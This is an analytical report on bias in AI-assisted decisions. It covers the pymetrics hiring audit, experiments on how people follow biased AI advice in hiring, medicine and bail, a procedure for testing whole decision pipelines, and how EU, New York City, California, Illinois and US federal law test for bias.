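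The excess could also arise because some applicants are stronger than others, even if employers don't share a vendor. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of passing any employer's screen and the other half have a 40% chance. Four employers with no common vendor judge them separately, and each rejects 40% of applicants on average. If rejections were independent across employers, 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of applicants would be rejected by all four. The true share is (0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴) / 2, or 6.6%.

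Bommasani and colleagues try to address this by applying their method to the earlier field experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of being rejected everywhere closely matched the independence baseline. For 20 applications, for instance, the baseline was 0.4% and the observed rate was 0.5%. They suggest the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to centralized assessment.

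This comparison is weak evidence. The experimenters had written the résumés to be equally appealing to each employer, which removes the differences in quality that would make employers agree about real people. Bommasani and colleagues also had to construct the "applicants" by grouping résumés with the same name and other details. One would expect a result close to independence from such data, whether or not the employers shared a vendor. A fairer comparison would follow real people who apply to several employers that use different vendors.

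There is still good reason to worry about a shared vendor. When four employers assess an applicant separately, the other three can still get it right if one makes a mistake. But if all four reuse the same game results, one poor performance can count against the applicant with each of them for 330 days.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and got usable results for 939 of them. No one was rejected by every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations had 52, or 11%. The researchers then considered what would happen if people applied to more positions, but only to ones that shared applicants with the positions they had chosen. On average, a person had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of being rejected from all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

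The study's claim that 25 applications nearly guarantee a recommendation is true only on average. The person with 52 recommendations would have about a 6% chance of getting none from 25 models drawn at random from the 495. With 939 people, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one person, so the figure of 25 depends on a few unlucky applicants.

### How far do the findings reach?

Race is missing for 59.8% of applicants. Much of this is probably not the applicants' choice, since employers decide whether pymetrics may ask, and the company told its auditors that over 75% of players complete the survey. The gaps therefore tend to remove whole positions from the analysis. Lichtenberg reports that 10.6% of "jobs in the dataset" had an adverse impact on Black applicants, but that figure is 82 of the 772 positions tested, and the results for the other 974 are unknown. The researchers expect that the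 true number of failures is higher than they could count. It almost certainly is, but the percentage could be higher or lower, because employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that don't.

Many of the positions may also fall outside US law. Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, and the most common city was London. Bana criticizes earlier research on pymetrics for including overseas positions, but the same criticism applies to this study. Where a position drew applicants from several countries, a gap between Asian and White applicants may partly be a gap between applicants from, say, India and Britain.

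The records end in 2022 and cover one vendor with an unusual method. A recruiter's critique, placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]*, faults commentators for treating a result about one game-based tool as a verdict on all AI hiring. That criticism of the commentary is fair, and Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about their own results. But the lesson about pooling is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the vendor. The researchers note that New York City's guidance on its hiring-audit law appears to tell auditors to merge data from different positions and employers.

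The study covered recommendations, not interviews or hires. Some employers divided "recommend" into two or more tiers. If they interviewed only the top tier, the gaps in interviews could have been larger or smaller than those in the table. An employer could also have ignored the recommendations, although that seems unlikely with thousands of applicants.

No one outside the company knows whether the games pick good employees. Wilson and colleagues saw a confidential presentation of validation studies and urged pymetrics to publish the results. An employer may be able to defend the gaps in court if the scores predict job performance well. If they predict little, tens of thousands of people lost a chance at a job for no good reason. Bana advises employers to find out by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of score and seeing how they do.

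## What changes when people act on the model's output?

The pymetrics records end with the recommendation, so they don't show how closely recruiters followed it. A person who reviews a model's output can remove its bias, pass it on or add to it. In experiments, people mostly pass the bias on when they have no strong opinion of their own. They may also overrule a model more often for one group than for another.

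### Choosing between equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to racially biased hiring advice. (This Wilson is not the auditor of pymetrics.) The study analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard decisions by people who weren't paying attention.

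The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias. Each participant decided once without advice, once with neutral advice, once with moderately biased advice and once with severely biased advice. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favored white candidates, then used those rates or reversed them.

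The table shows how often the advice favored white candidates, and how often people chose two white candidates and one other.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favors white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favors the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
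| Severely favors white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severely favors the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices differed reliably from the model's advice only when the advice was severely biased, and even then they agreed with it 85% to 91% of the time. When severely biased advice favored white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. With moderately biased advice, the ratio was 0.71, still below the four-fifths threshold.

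The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without giving up a better candidate. The experiment shows that people let an AI break ties, which matters when many applicants are similar. It does not show that they would pass over a clearly better candidate. Each participant also saw only one list of each kind and so had little chance to notice a pattern, while a recruiter who used the same tool for months might notice one.

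Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when severely biased advice matched common stereotypes, recommending white candidates for high-status jobs and the others for low-status ones. When severely biased advice reversed the stereotypes, their choices shifted by an average of 49 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people recognise familiar biases more easily, though this analysis was exploratory.

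An implicit association test seemed to help most. This timed sorting task is meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants took the test first. They chose Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The significant result was a general shift away from stereotyped choices across all kinds of advice. The paper doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased AI.

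### Doctors with an equally accurate assistant

A model with almost no gap between groups can also widen the gap in people's decisions. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed doctors photographs of 46 skin diseases. The doctors gave up to three possible diagnoses, saw a suggestion from an image classifier, and could then adopt it, add it to their list or ignore it. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors.

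Without help, the dermatologists listed the right disease 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin than on light skin. The classifier was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But they also widened the primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not change significantly.

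A simple model shows how equal suggestions can produce unequal gains:

accuracy with help = a + (1 − a) × m × c

Here a is the share of cases the doctor gets right alone, m is the chance that the suggestion is right when the doctor is wrong, and c is the chance that the doctor then accepts it. The formula leaves out cases where a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, which were rare in this experiment.

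Suppose a doctor working alone is right 15% of the time for both light and dark skin, and the model's suggestion is right in 40% of the cases the doctor gets wrong. If the doctor accepts 60% of those correct suggestions for light skin but only 40% for dark skin, accuracy rises to 35% for light skin and 29% for dark skin. A test of the model alone doesn't measure how often the doctor accepts correct suggestions, or how often the model is right when the doctor is wrong. The second rate can differ between groups even when the model's overall accuracy is the same, because overall accuracy includes cases the doctor would have got right anyway.

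Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so may be less able to judge the suggestions. Consistent with this explanation, primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients did seven points worse on dark skin than on light before they received help.

A smaller experiment with a language model found no widening of the gap between patient groups. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors watch an actor describe chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman perform the same script. The doctors answered four questions about risk and treatment, then could change each answer after reading advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has long since surpassed. Everyone read the same prepared text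 for the first two questions and could chat with the model for the last two.

Doctors' scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The advice helped both groups of doctors about equally, so the original 16-point gap barely changed. The researchers don't know why the doctors did better for the Black woman, since an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. They suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

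The study is too small to establish that such advice is harmless. It covers one case, with 25 doctors in each group. If individual doctors' gains typically varied by 0.8 of a question, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' gains would be about 11 percentage points, twice the widening that Groh and colleagues found.

### Judges who overrule a score

US courts have used risk scores for decades, so there is evidence from real decisions. Most of these tools are far simpler than a foundation model. For example, *Man and Machine*, a review of the research (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), explains that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score for decisions before trial, adds up points for nine factors. Studies of these tools are useful here as evidence of how judges treat advice.

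In June 2011, Kentucky added a recommendation to the risk scores that judges already received. If the predicted risk was low enough, judges were advised not to require money for the defendant's release. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), following the recommendations in every case would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

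The economist Alex Albright used the 2011 change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 50% more common. That fits the small rise in releases, because some defendants who don't get lenient bail can still pay for their release. But judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges seemed to read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants.

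Such selective overriding can create a disparity that is absent from the tool's recommendations. In an invented example, a tool recommends release without payment for 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants, so its impact ratio is 1. If judges overrule 30% of these recommendations for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, 42% of white defendants and 33% of Black defendants are released without payment. The impact ratio of the whole process is then 0.79.

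Judges may override scores unequally across groups without being prejudiced, because they know things that the score leaves out, such as details of the alleged crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm would have, partly by giving more weight to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. In Virginia, where judges received risk scores at sentencing, Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the recommendation. Age, employment and marital status also predicted departures from it.

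The best evidence on overall effects comes from the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not others. When they saw it, their decisions agreed with it 70% of the time, though they would presumably have reached many of the same decisions without it. Seeing it did not significantly change their error rates, either overall or by race or gender.

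That result rules out a large effect, but not a moderate difference between groups. Suppose 30% of defendants had the outcome of interest, and the trial divided its cases equally between two racial groups and between judges who saw the score and judges who did not. The margin of error for the difference between the score's effects on the two groups would be about eight percentage points. If the groups were unequal in size, the margin would be wider.

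### Why people defer, and when they don't

The participants in the hiring experiment followed advice closely, while Kentucky's judges usually overruled it. The participants had no stake in the outcome and no reason to prefer one candidate. Judges have firm opinions and may face blame if someone they release commits a crime. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation gives them "cover", because a mistake hurts a judge less if it matches the official advice. If so, advice can change judges' decisions without changing their opinion of the defendant.

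Deferring to a model also saves people effort. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine hypotheses. The recommendations shifted people's own threshold for saying "yes" without making them better at telling cases apart. People who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on where they set the threshold.

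Scepticism about AI may not do much to stop people from following its advice either. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI tended to accept its advice when the recommendations were inconsistent.

Time pressure probably makes people more likely to defer to the model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé because real recruiters work quickly. But they gave everyone the same limit, so their experiment can't show how much more independently people would decide with extra time.

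How the advice is presented also matters. Castleman and colleagues found that language models often name a winner when two candidates are equally qualified, instead of reporting a tie. A recruiter who sees only the winner's name can't tell that the candidates were equally qualified. In the skin-disease experiment, Groh and colleagues varied the order of three buttons. Doctors adopted the suggestion as their leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often when the button for doing so came last instead of first. Their leading diagnoses were also less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care doctors. A company could therefore change the results for patients by reordering the buttons, even if the model stayed the same.

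### Recruiters' sense of control

Recruiters often describe AI as a helper that leaves the decision to them. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who use generative AI. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another let software screen applicants and could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to an interview, but still felt in control because the software followed instructions. A third saw no need to double-check which applicants an AI filter had removed.

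In many of these companies, AI shaped the decision before it reached the recruiter, by drafting job requirements, interview questions and scoring guides and by summarising what candidates had said. One recruiter passed the summaries to hiring managers and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A manager who compares two candidates by their summaries can't correct for something the software left out of one. Recruiters also can't overrule a rejection if the software never shows them the applicant.

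Some recruiters suspected that candidates had used AI to produce perfect résumés, so they relied more on "vibe checks" and their own sense of who would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this may bring back the personal biases that employers hoped software would remove. But one interviewee, who had been reluctant to hire an applicant because a colleague knew the person, changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well on a practical test.

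These interviews explain how bias could enter or leave the process, but they don't measure it. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of their interviewees, and those who agreed may not be typical.

### Would a warning help?

An employer or court could warn people about a model's bias while they make decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 members of the public who decided whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners. Participants decided without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers had made the advice equally favorable to every group and generated the charts at random.

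For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between groups, ignoring its direction. The average gap was smallest with the chart, and they conclude that such warnings make decisions fairer. But participants made eight decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and gaps that arise by chance shrink as a person makes more decisions. The table compares the published gaps with the average gap for an imaginary person who treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time, close to the participants' actual accuracy.

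| Condition | Decisions per group | Gap expected from chance | Gap between sexes | Gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| AI advice | 8 | 19 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| AI advice and chart | 16 | 14 points | 11 points | 11 points |

Chance can explain the whole decline, and there is no sign here that participants were biased in any condition. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they do. A fair test would use the same number of decisions in each condition and include biased advice to see whether the warning helps people resist it.

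### What a test of the model alone would have predicted

A test of the model alone would have predicted the hiring results well, because people largely copied the model's advice. It would have predicted results less well when doctors or judges brought their own knowledge and habits to the decision. The table's prediction for the randomised trial comes from a comparison in which the Public Safety Assessment made more errors than judges who decided without it.

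| Setting | Prediction from the model alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, with moderately biased advice | A racial gap | People reproduced nearly the same gap |
| Skin disease | Similar accuracy across skin tones | Primary-care doctors' gap grew by five points |
| Chest pain | The same advice for both patients on the first two questions | Both scores rose, and a gap of about 15 points remained |
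| Kentucky bail | The same recommendation for the same score | Judges overruled leniency more often for Black defendants |
| Randomised trial of a risk score | More errors if judges followed it | No significant change in errors |

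## How can the whole decision pipeline be tested, and by whom?

An organisation can follow people through the whole process and count how many from each group reach the end. It can then find gaps that a test of the model would miss. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to get records of the people who drop out early and to work out why they do.

### The procedure

1. List every step between the people the process is meant to serve and the final result, including steps that don't involve AI.
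2. Record how many people from each group enter and leave each step.
3. Compare the final outcome between groups.
4. If there is a gap, compare the groups' rates at each step to find where it arises.
5. Change one step and measure the final outcome again.
6. Keep measuring, because the people, the staff and the model will all change.

Black and colleagues recommend a similar cycle for people who build models, who would look for the design choice behind a disparity, try an alternative, test again, and keep testing while the model is in use. They surveyed the research and found that most of it concerned modelling and little concerned deployment or monitoring, so organisations have few ready-made tools for the later steps.

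The list should state exactly what each step decides. In Black and colleagues' classroom exercise, some members of a team working on organ transplants described the model's task as deciding who should receive an organ, while others described it as predicting who would. A tester needs records of medical need to check whether a model picks the people who should receive organs. A model that predicts who would receive one can score well by repeating the bias in past decisions.

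### An invented example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ill patients in each of two groups. The percentages show the share who pass from the previous step.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The hospital scans them | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |
| The model finds the illness | 810 (90%) | 720 (90%) |
| A clinician acts and treats them | 770 (95%) | 648 (90%) |

A test of the model would show no gap between the groups, because the model finds 90% of the scanned cases in both. But the hospital treats 77% of the ill patients in group A and 65% of those in group B, a difference of about 122 people.

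To locate the gap, the tester can change one of group B's rates at a time:

- Scan 90% instead of 80%: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 729 treated, or 81 more.
- Act on 95% of findings instead of 90%: 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 684 treated, or 36 more.

Making both changes would close the whole gap. That adds about five more people than 81 and 36 combined, because some patients need both the extra scan and a clinician who acts on it.

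Improving the model would help patients but would not close the gap between the groups. If the model found 95% of cases in both groups, the hospital would treat 812 people in group A and 684 in group B, and the difference would grow to 128. Even if it found every case among group B's scans, the hospital would treat only 720 people in that group.

The result also depends on which patients the hospital counts. If it counted only patients it had scanned, it would find that it treated 85.5% of the ill patients in group A and 81% of those in group B, a gap of 4.5 percentage points instead of 12.

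These calculations assume that the newly scanned patients would be like the ones the hospital already scans. If their illness were at an earlier stage and the model detected only 60% of cases, scanning 100 more ill people would lead to 54 more patients being treated instead of 81. The hospital therefore has to measure again after the change.

In practice, a hospital doesn't know how many ill people it failed to scan. To estimate the number, it can look for later diagnoses in its own records or a disease register, or scan a random sample of the patients it would otherwise have left out. Suppose it would have left out 4,000 people in group B, but scans a random 400 of them and finds that 20 are ill. The best estimate is then that 200 of the 4,000 are ill, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 300. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than assuming that none of them are ill.

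A hospital may also learn that it has a gap before it can tell where the gap arises. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference between 77% and 65% takes about 220 ill people per group, but detecting the difference between clinicians' rates of 95% and 90% takes about 430 findings per group.

An employer can follow the same procedure from the job advertisement through the application, assessment, interview and offer to the first day at work. It would usually compare selection rates.

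### What each kind of test can prove

Raman and colleagues sort fairness tests by whether they happen before or after release, whether they use real or artificial data, and whether insiders or outsiders run them. They conclude that no single kind of test is enough. The test designs below all use real cases, but they support different conclusions.

| Design | What it can prove | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
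| Replay of past cases | How the model's outputs differ between groups, and how another threshold would change them | Doesn't show how staff would respond; misses people with no records |
| Silent running beside current practice | Whether the model works on current cases and equipment | Doesn't show how staff would respond; takes weeks or months |
| Staged introduction | Whether outcomes changed more at sites that had started using the model | Other differences between sites can mislead |
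| Randomised trial | Whether a change caused a difference in outcomes | Slow and expensive; needs many people |
| Outside audit | Whatever the auditor's data and access allow | Depends on the organisation's cooperation |

In a replay, the tester runs a stored model on old cases. This is usually the cheapest design, and it allows comparisons that would be impossible in real life. Bommasani and colleagues, for instance, learned how hundreds of pymetrics models would have judged the same applicants. They could do this because such a model always gives the same person the same score. But a language model may answer differently each time, and its provider may withdraw it, as happened with GPT-3.5-turbo during Keita and colleagues' salary study.

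In silent running, the model processes current cases but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. This can reveal that a new scanner has made the model less accurate, or that some clinics' images never reach it. The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if the model flags an urgent illness that the doctor has missed. Telling the doctor could save the patient, but the doctor's decisions would then no longer show what happens without the model. Neither replay nor silent running would find the gap in the invented example, because both would start with scanned patients and stop at the model's output.

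A staged introduction starts at some sites before others. The tester compares how much the gap changed at each kind of site over the same period:

effect = change at sites that started − change at sites that had not

Suppose the treatment gap falls from 12 to 7 percentage points at the early sites and from 12 to 10 at the others. The tester would attribute 3 of the 5 points to the new process, because the gap also fell by 2 points elsewhere. This assumes that the early sites would otherwise have changed at the same pace as the rest, which may not be true if managers choose the keenest hospitals to go first. Randomizing the order makes the comparison much more reliable.

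In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, clinicians or clinics use the new process. This design gives the best evidence of cause but needs a lot of people. In the invented example, showing that wider scanning raises group B's treatment rate from 65% to 73% would take about 510 ill members of group B with the change and 510 without it. Showing that it narrows the gap between the groups would take about 930 ill people from each group with the change and another 930 from each group without it, because the tester must compare two uncertain effects.

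If the trial assigns clinicians instead of patients, these numbers grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and r measures how similar results are among patients of the same clinician. With 50 patients per clinician and an r of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial needs almost twice as many people. Assigning clinicians may still be the right choice, because a doctor who learns something from the new process will still know it when treating a patient under the old one.

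Monitoring a new process also has to allow for chance. If clinicians receive 60 findings about group B each month and normally act on 90% of them, the monthly figure could easily be anywhere from 82% to 98%. A manager who responded to every dip would mostly be reacting to random variation. It is better to combine several months of data, and to run a new test whenever the organisation changes the model, the threshold or the instructions to staff.

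### Outside audits

An outside auditor can use any of these designs. The main advantage of using one is that they have less reason to hide a bad result. However, organisations often give auditors limited data and access.

Audits can also be too slow, as Black and colleagues show with the example of Upstart, an online lender. In 2020 Upstart and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would investigate the company's lending model. The NAACP was concerned that the model used details of applicants' education, such as their college. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then tested model after model with different combinations of inputs, looking for one that was about as accurate but produced less disparity.

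They found a less discriminatory model, but it performed somewhat worse, and it was unclear whether the law would treat it as an adequate replacement. By then, Upstart had updated the model under investigation. Black and colleagues argue, plausibly, that better tools for tracing the cause of a disparity could have made the search faster, but nobody tested this in Upstart's case.

People inside a company can often see more than outsiders can. Raman and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of how its chatbot responded to users from different backgrounds, which required private conversations that outsiders could not have obtained. But the pymetrics study shows that outsiders can work independently with a company's own data.

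Companies can also collect complaints. These work well for catching offensive answers, which users can see and report, but badly for catching unequal selection, because a rejected applicant doesn't know how the system treated everyone else.

### Privacy

All these comparisons require knowing which groups people belong to, and some people have good reason not to disclose this. Raman and colleagues mention noncitizens and queer people, who may face greater surveillance if an organisation records their identity. They recommend collecting only the attributes needed and restricting who can see them. An employer could, for example, keep applicants' race in a separate database that recruiters cannot open.

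Publishing results can also reveal how individual patients were treated. If a clinic has only one Native American patient with a disease and reports that it treated none, anyone who knows the patient can work out that the patient went untreated. The clinic can withhold such counts from the public and still show them to an auditor, but if it withholds them from everyone, the results leave out the smallest groups.

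### Dividing the work

Raman and colleagues give providers and deployers different duties, because each knows things that the other doesn't.

| Providers should | Deployers should |
|---|---|
| Study how training and adaptation affect fairness in later applications | Test the system before and after people start using it |
| Disclose which organisations use the model and in what fields | Disclose what they use it for and how they have modified it |
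| Give outside researchers enough information to do this work if they can't do it themselves | Disclose which groups their users belong to and how the system personalises its answers |

They do not ask providers to remove all bias from a base model. A model that refuses to produce racist language, for instance, might be useless for finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people from buying a home because of their race.

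The researchers want providers to disclose their customers. If several employers reject an applicant, an investigator needs to know whether the employers' tools run on the same foundation model. Otherwise, each company can blame another. Providers may regard their customer lists as trade secrets, so the researchers suggest that some of this information could go only to regulators or certification bodies.

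One objection is that many deployers have neither the data nor the skill for this. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* notes that many employers don't record applicants' race and gender. The students in Black and colleagues' exercise had training in machine learning and still struggled to find causes, and a small clinic or shop may have no one with that training. A small deployer may also have too few cases for any test to be informative. Raman and colleagues accept part of this objection and want duties to depend on the possible harm and the organisation's resources, partly because heavy rules could drive out small companies and strengthen large ones.

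The objection is convincing against requiring every deployer to diagnose its own model, but much weaker against requiring deployers to count who enters and who leaves the pipeline. In the invented example, that count took only four numbers per group. The provider could test the model's 90% detection rate, but only the hospital, as the deployer, knows whom it scanned and whom it treated.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sensible principle for assigning the remaining tasks. An organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. A provider with 500 hospital customers could write the counting software and compare the results across hospitals. It should also report each hospital separately,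 since pooling results across pymetrics's positions hid the worst gaps. An outside auditor could then check the provider's work.

### What the law tests

Legal duties don't follow this division closely. Some laws examine the model or its data, some examine a tool's recommendations, and others examine the outcome. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Law | Who has the main duty | What it tests | Status |
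|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules on bias | Provider | The model's data | Begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer | A tool's results | In force since July 2023 |
| California employment rules | Employer | Outcomes, if someone makes a claim | In force |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employer | Outcomes of using AI | AI provisions in force since January 2026 |
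| US federal employment law | Employer | Outcomes of a hiring practice | In force, but federal agencies have retreated from enforcing it |

### The European Union

The AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as the CV-sorting and credit-scoring software listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*. *Article 10* of the act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to examine the data they use to train, validate and test these systems for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination.

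That is mainly a test of the model and its data. In the invented example, a provider could comply fully and never learn that the hospital scanned fewer people in group B. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems. Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders, must also assess the risks to fundamental rights before using such a system. But that assessment is a forecast, and the act does not require deployers to compare final outcomes between groups.

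These rules begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Many papers and guides give the old date of August 2026, which an amending law changed when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up oversight bodies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

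Some systems may remain exempt from the rules for much longer. The rules apply to high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates only once someone significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes, but a private employer could keep using an old CV-sorting tool indefinitely.

The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, religion and health, but the new Article 4a lets deployers, as well as providers, use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The official text says that deployers' own actions can cause bias, but the article states that they have no obligation to look for it.

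Two of the article's safeguards could hinder testing of the whole pipeline. No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, which seems to make it difficult for an outside auditor to check individual records or for a provider to combine them across hospitals. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so it may have to collect new data to find out whether the bias has returned. These limits don't apply to sex and age, which are not among the specially protected categories.

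The amendment does more to help companies that build on someone else's model. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its documentation and the system's known weaknesses, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes. The supplier of a model that forms part of a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access it will give, even if the model is a general-purpose one with an open-source licence.

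### New York City

Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that the audit measures only disparate impact, also called adverse impact, by race and gender. The audit therefore tests the tool's results but not whom the employer interviews or hires. The employer may keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

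Few employers have published an audit. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, student investigators checked 267 employers with open jobs in the city and found audit reports from 14, or 5%. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by November 2024 and found one for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These low figures don't prove that most employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so an employer can claim to be exempt because a recruiter makes the final decision. Raman and colleagues criticise this gap because human oversight often fails to prevent bias, as it did in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues.

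Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the responsible city department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the department had found one. The department struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

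Enforcement in New York City may be increasing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a department with more money, more staff, a new data-analysis division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. More enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still test only the tool and not the whole decision pipeline.

### California, Illinois and the federal retreat

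California applies its ordinary discrimination law to automated decisions. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that employers remain liable for discriminatory decisions even when AI made or heavily influenced them, and that lawmakers are considering further requirements to test these systems. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from such systems for four years. The rules don't require a bias test, but whether an employer ran one and how it responded to the results can count for or against the employer in a dispute.

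Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Like California's rules, the prohibition covers AI's effect on people, so an employer can't rely on a vendor's good test results if its own use of the tool discriminates.

Federal law is moving the other way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its offices to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. In 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the federal hiring guidelines, and the commission plans to rescind its interpretation of them.

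Congress has not repealed the statute, so applicants can still sue over the outcome of a hiring practice. But without an agency to investigate, they need to obtain the evidence themselves, and most of it is in employers' records. This gives employers a reason not to record outcomes by group, because those records could help someone sue them. California's rules, however, give employers there a reason to test for bias, because those that never did may find it harder to defend themselves.
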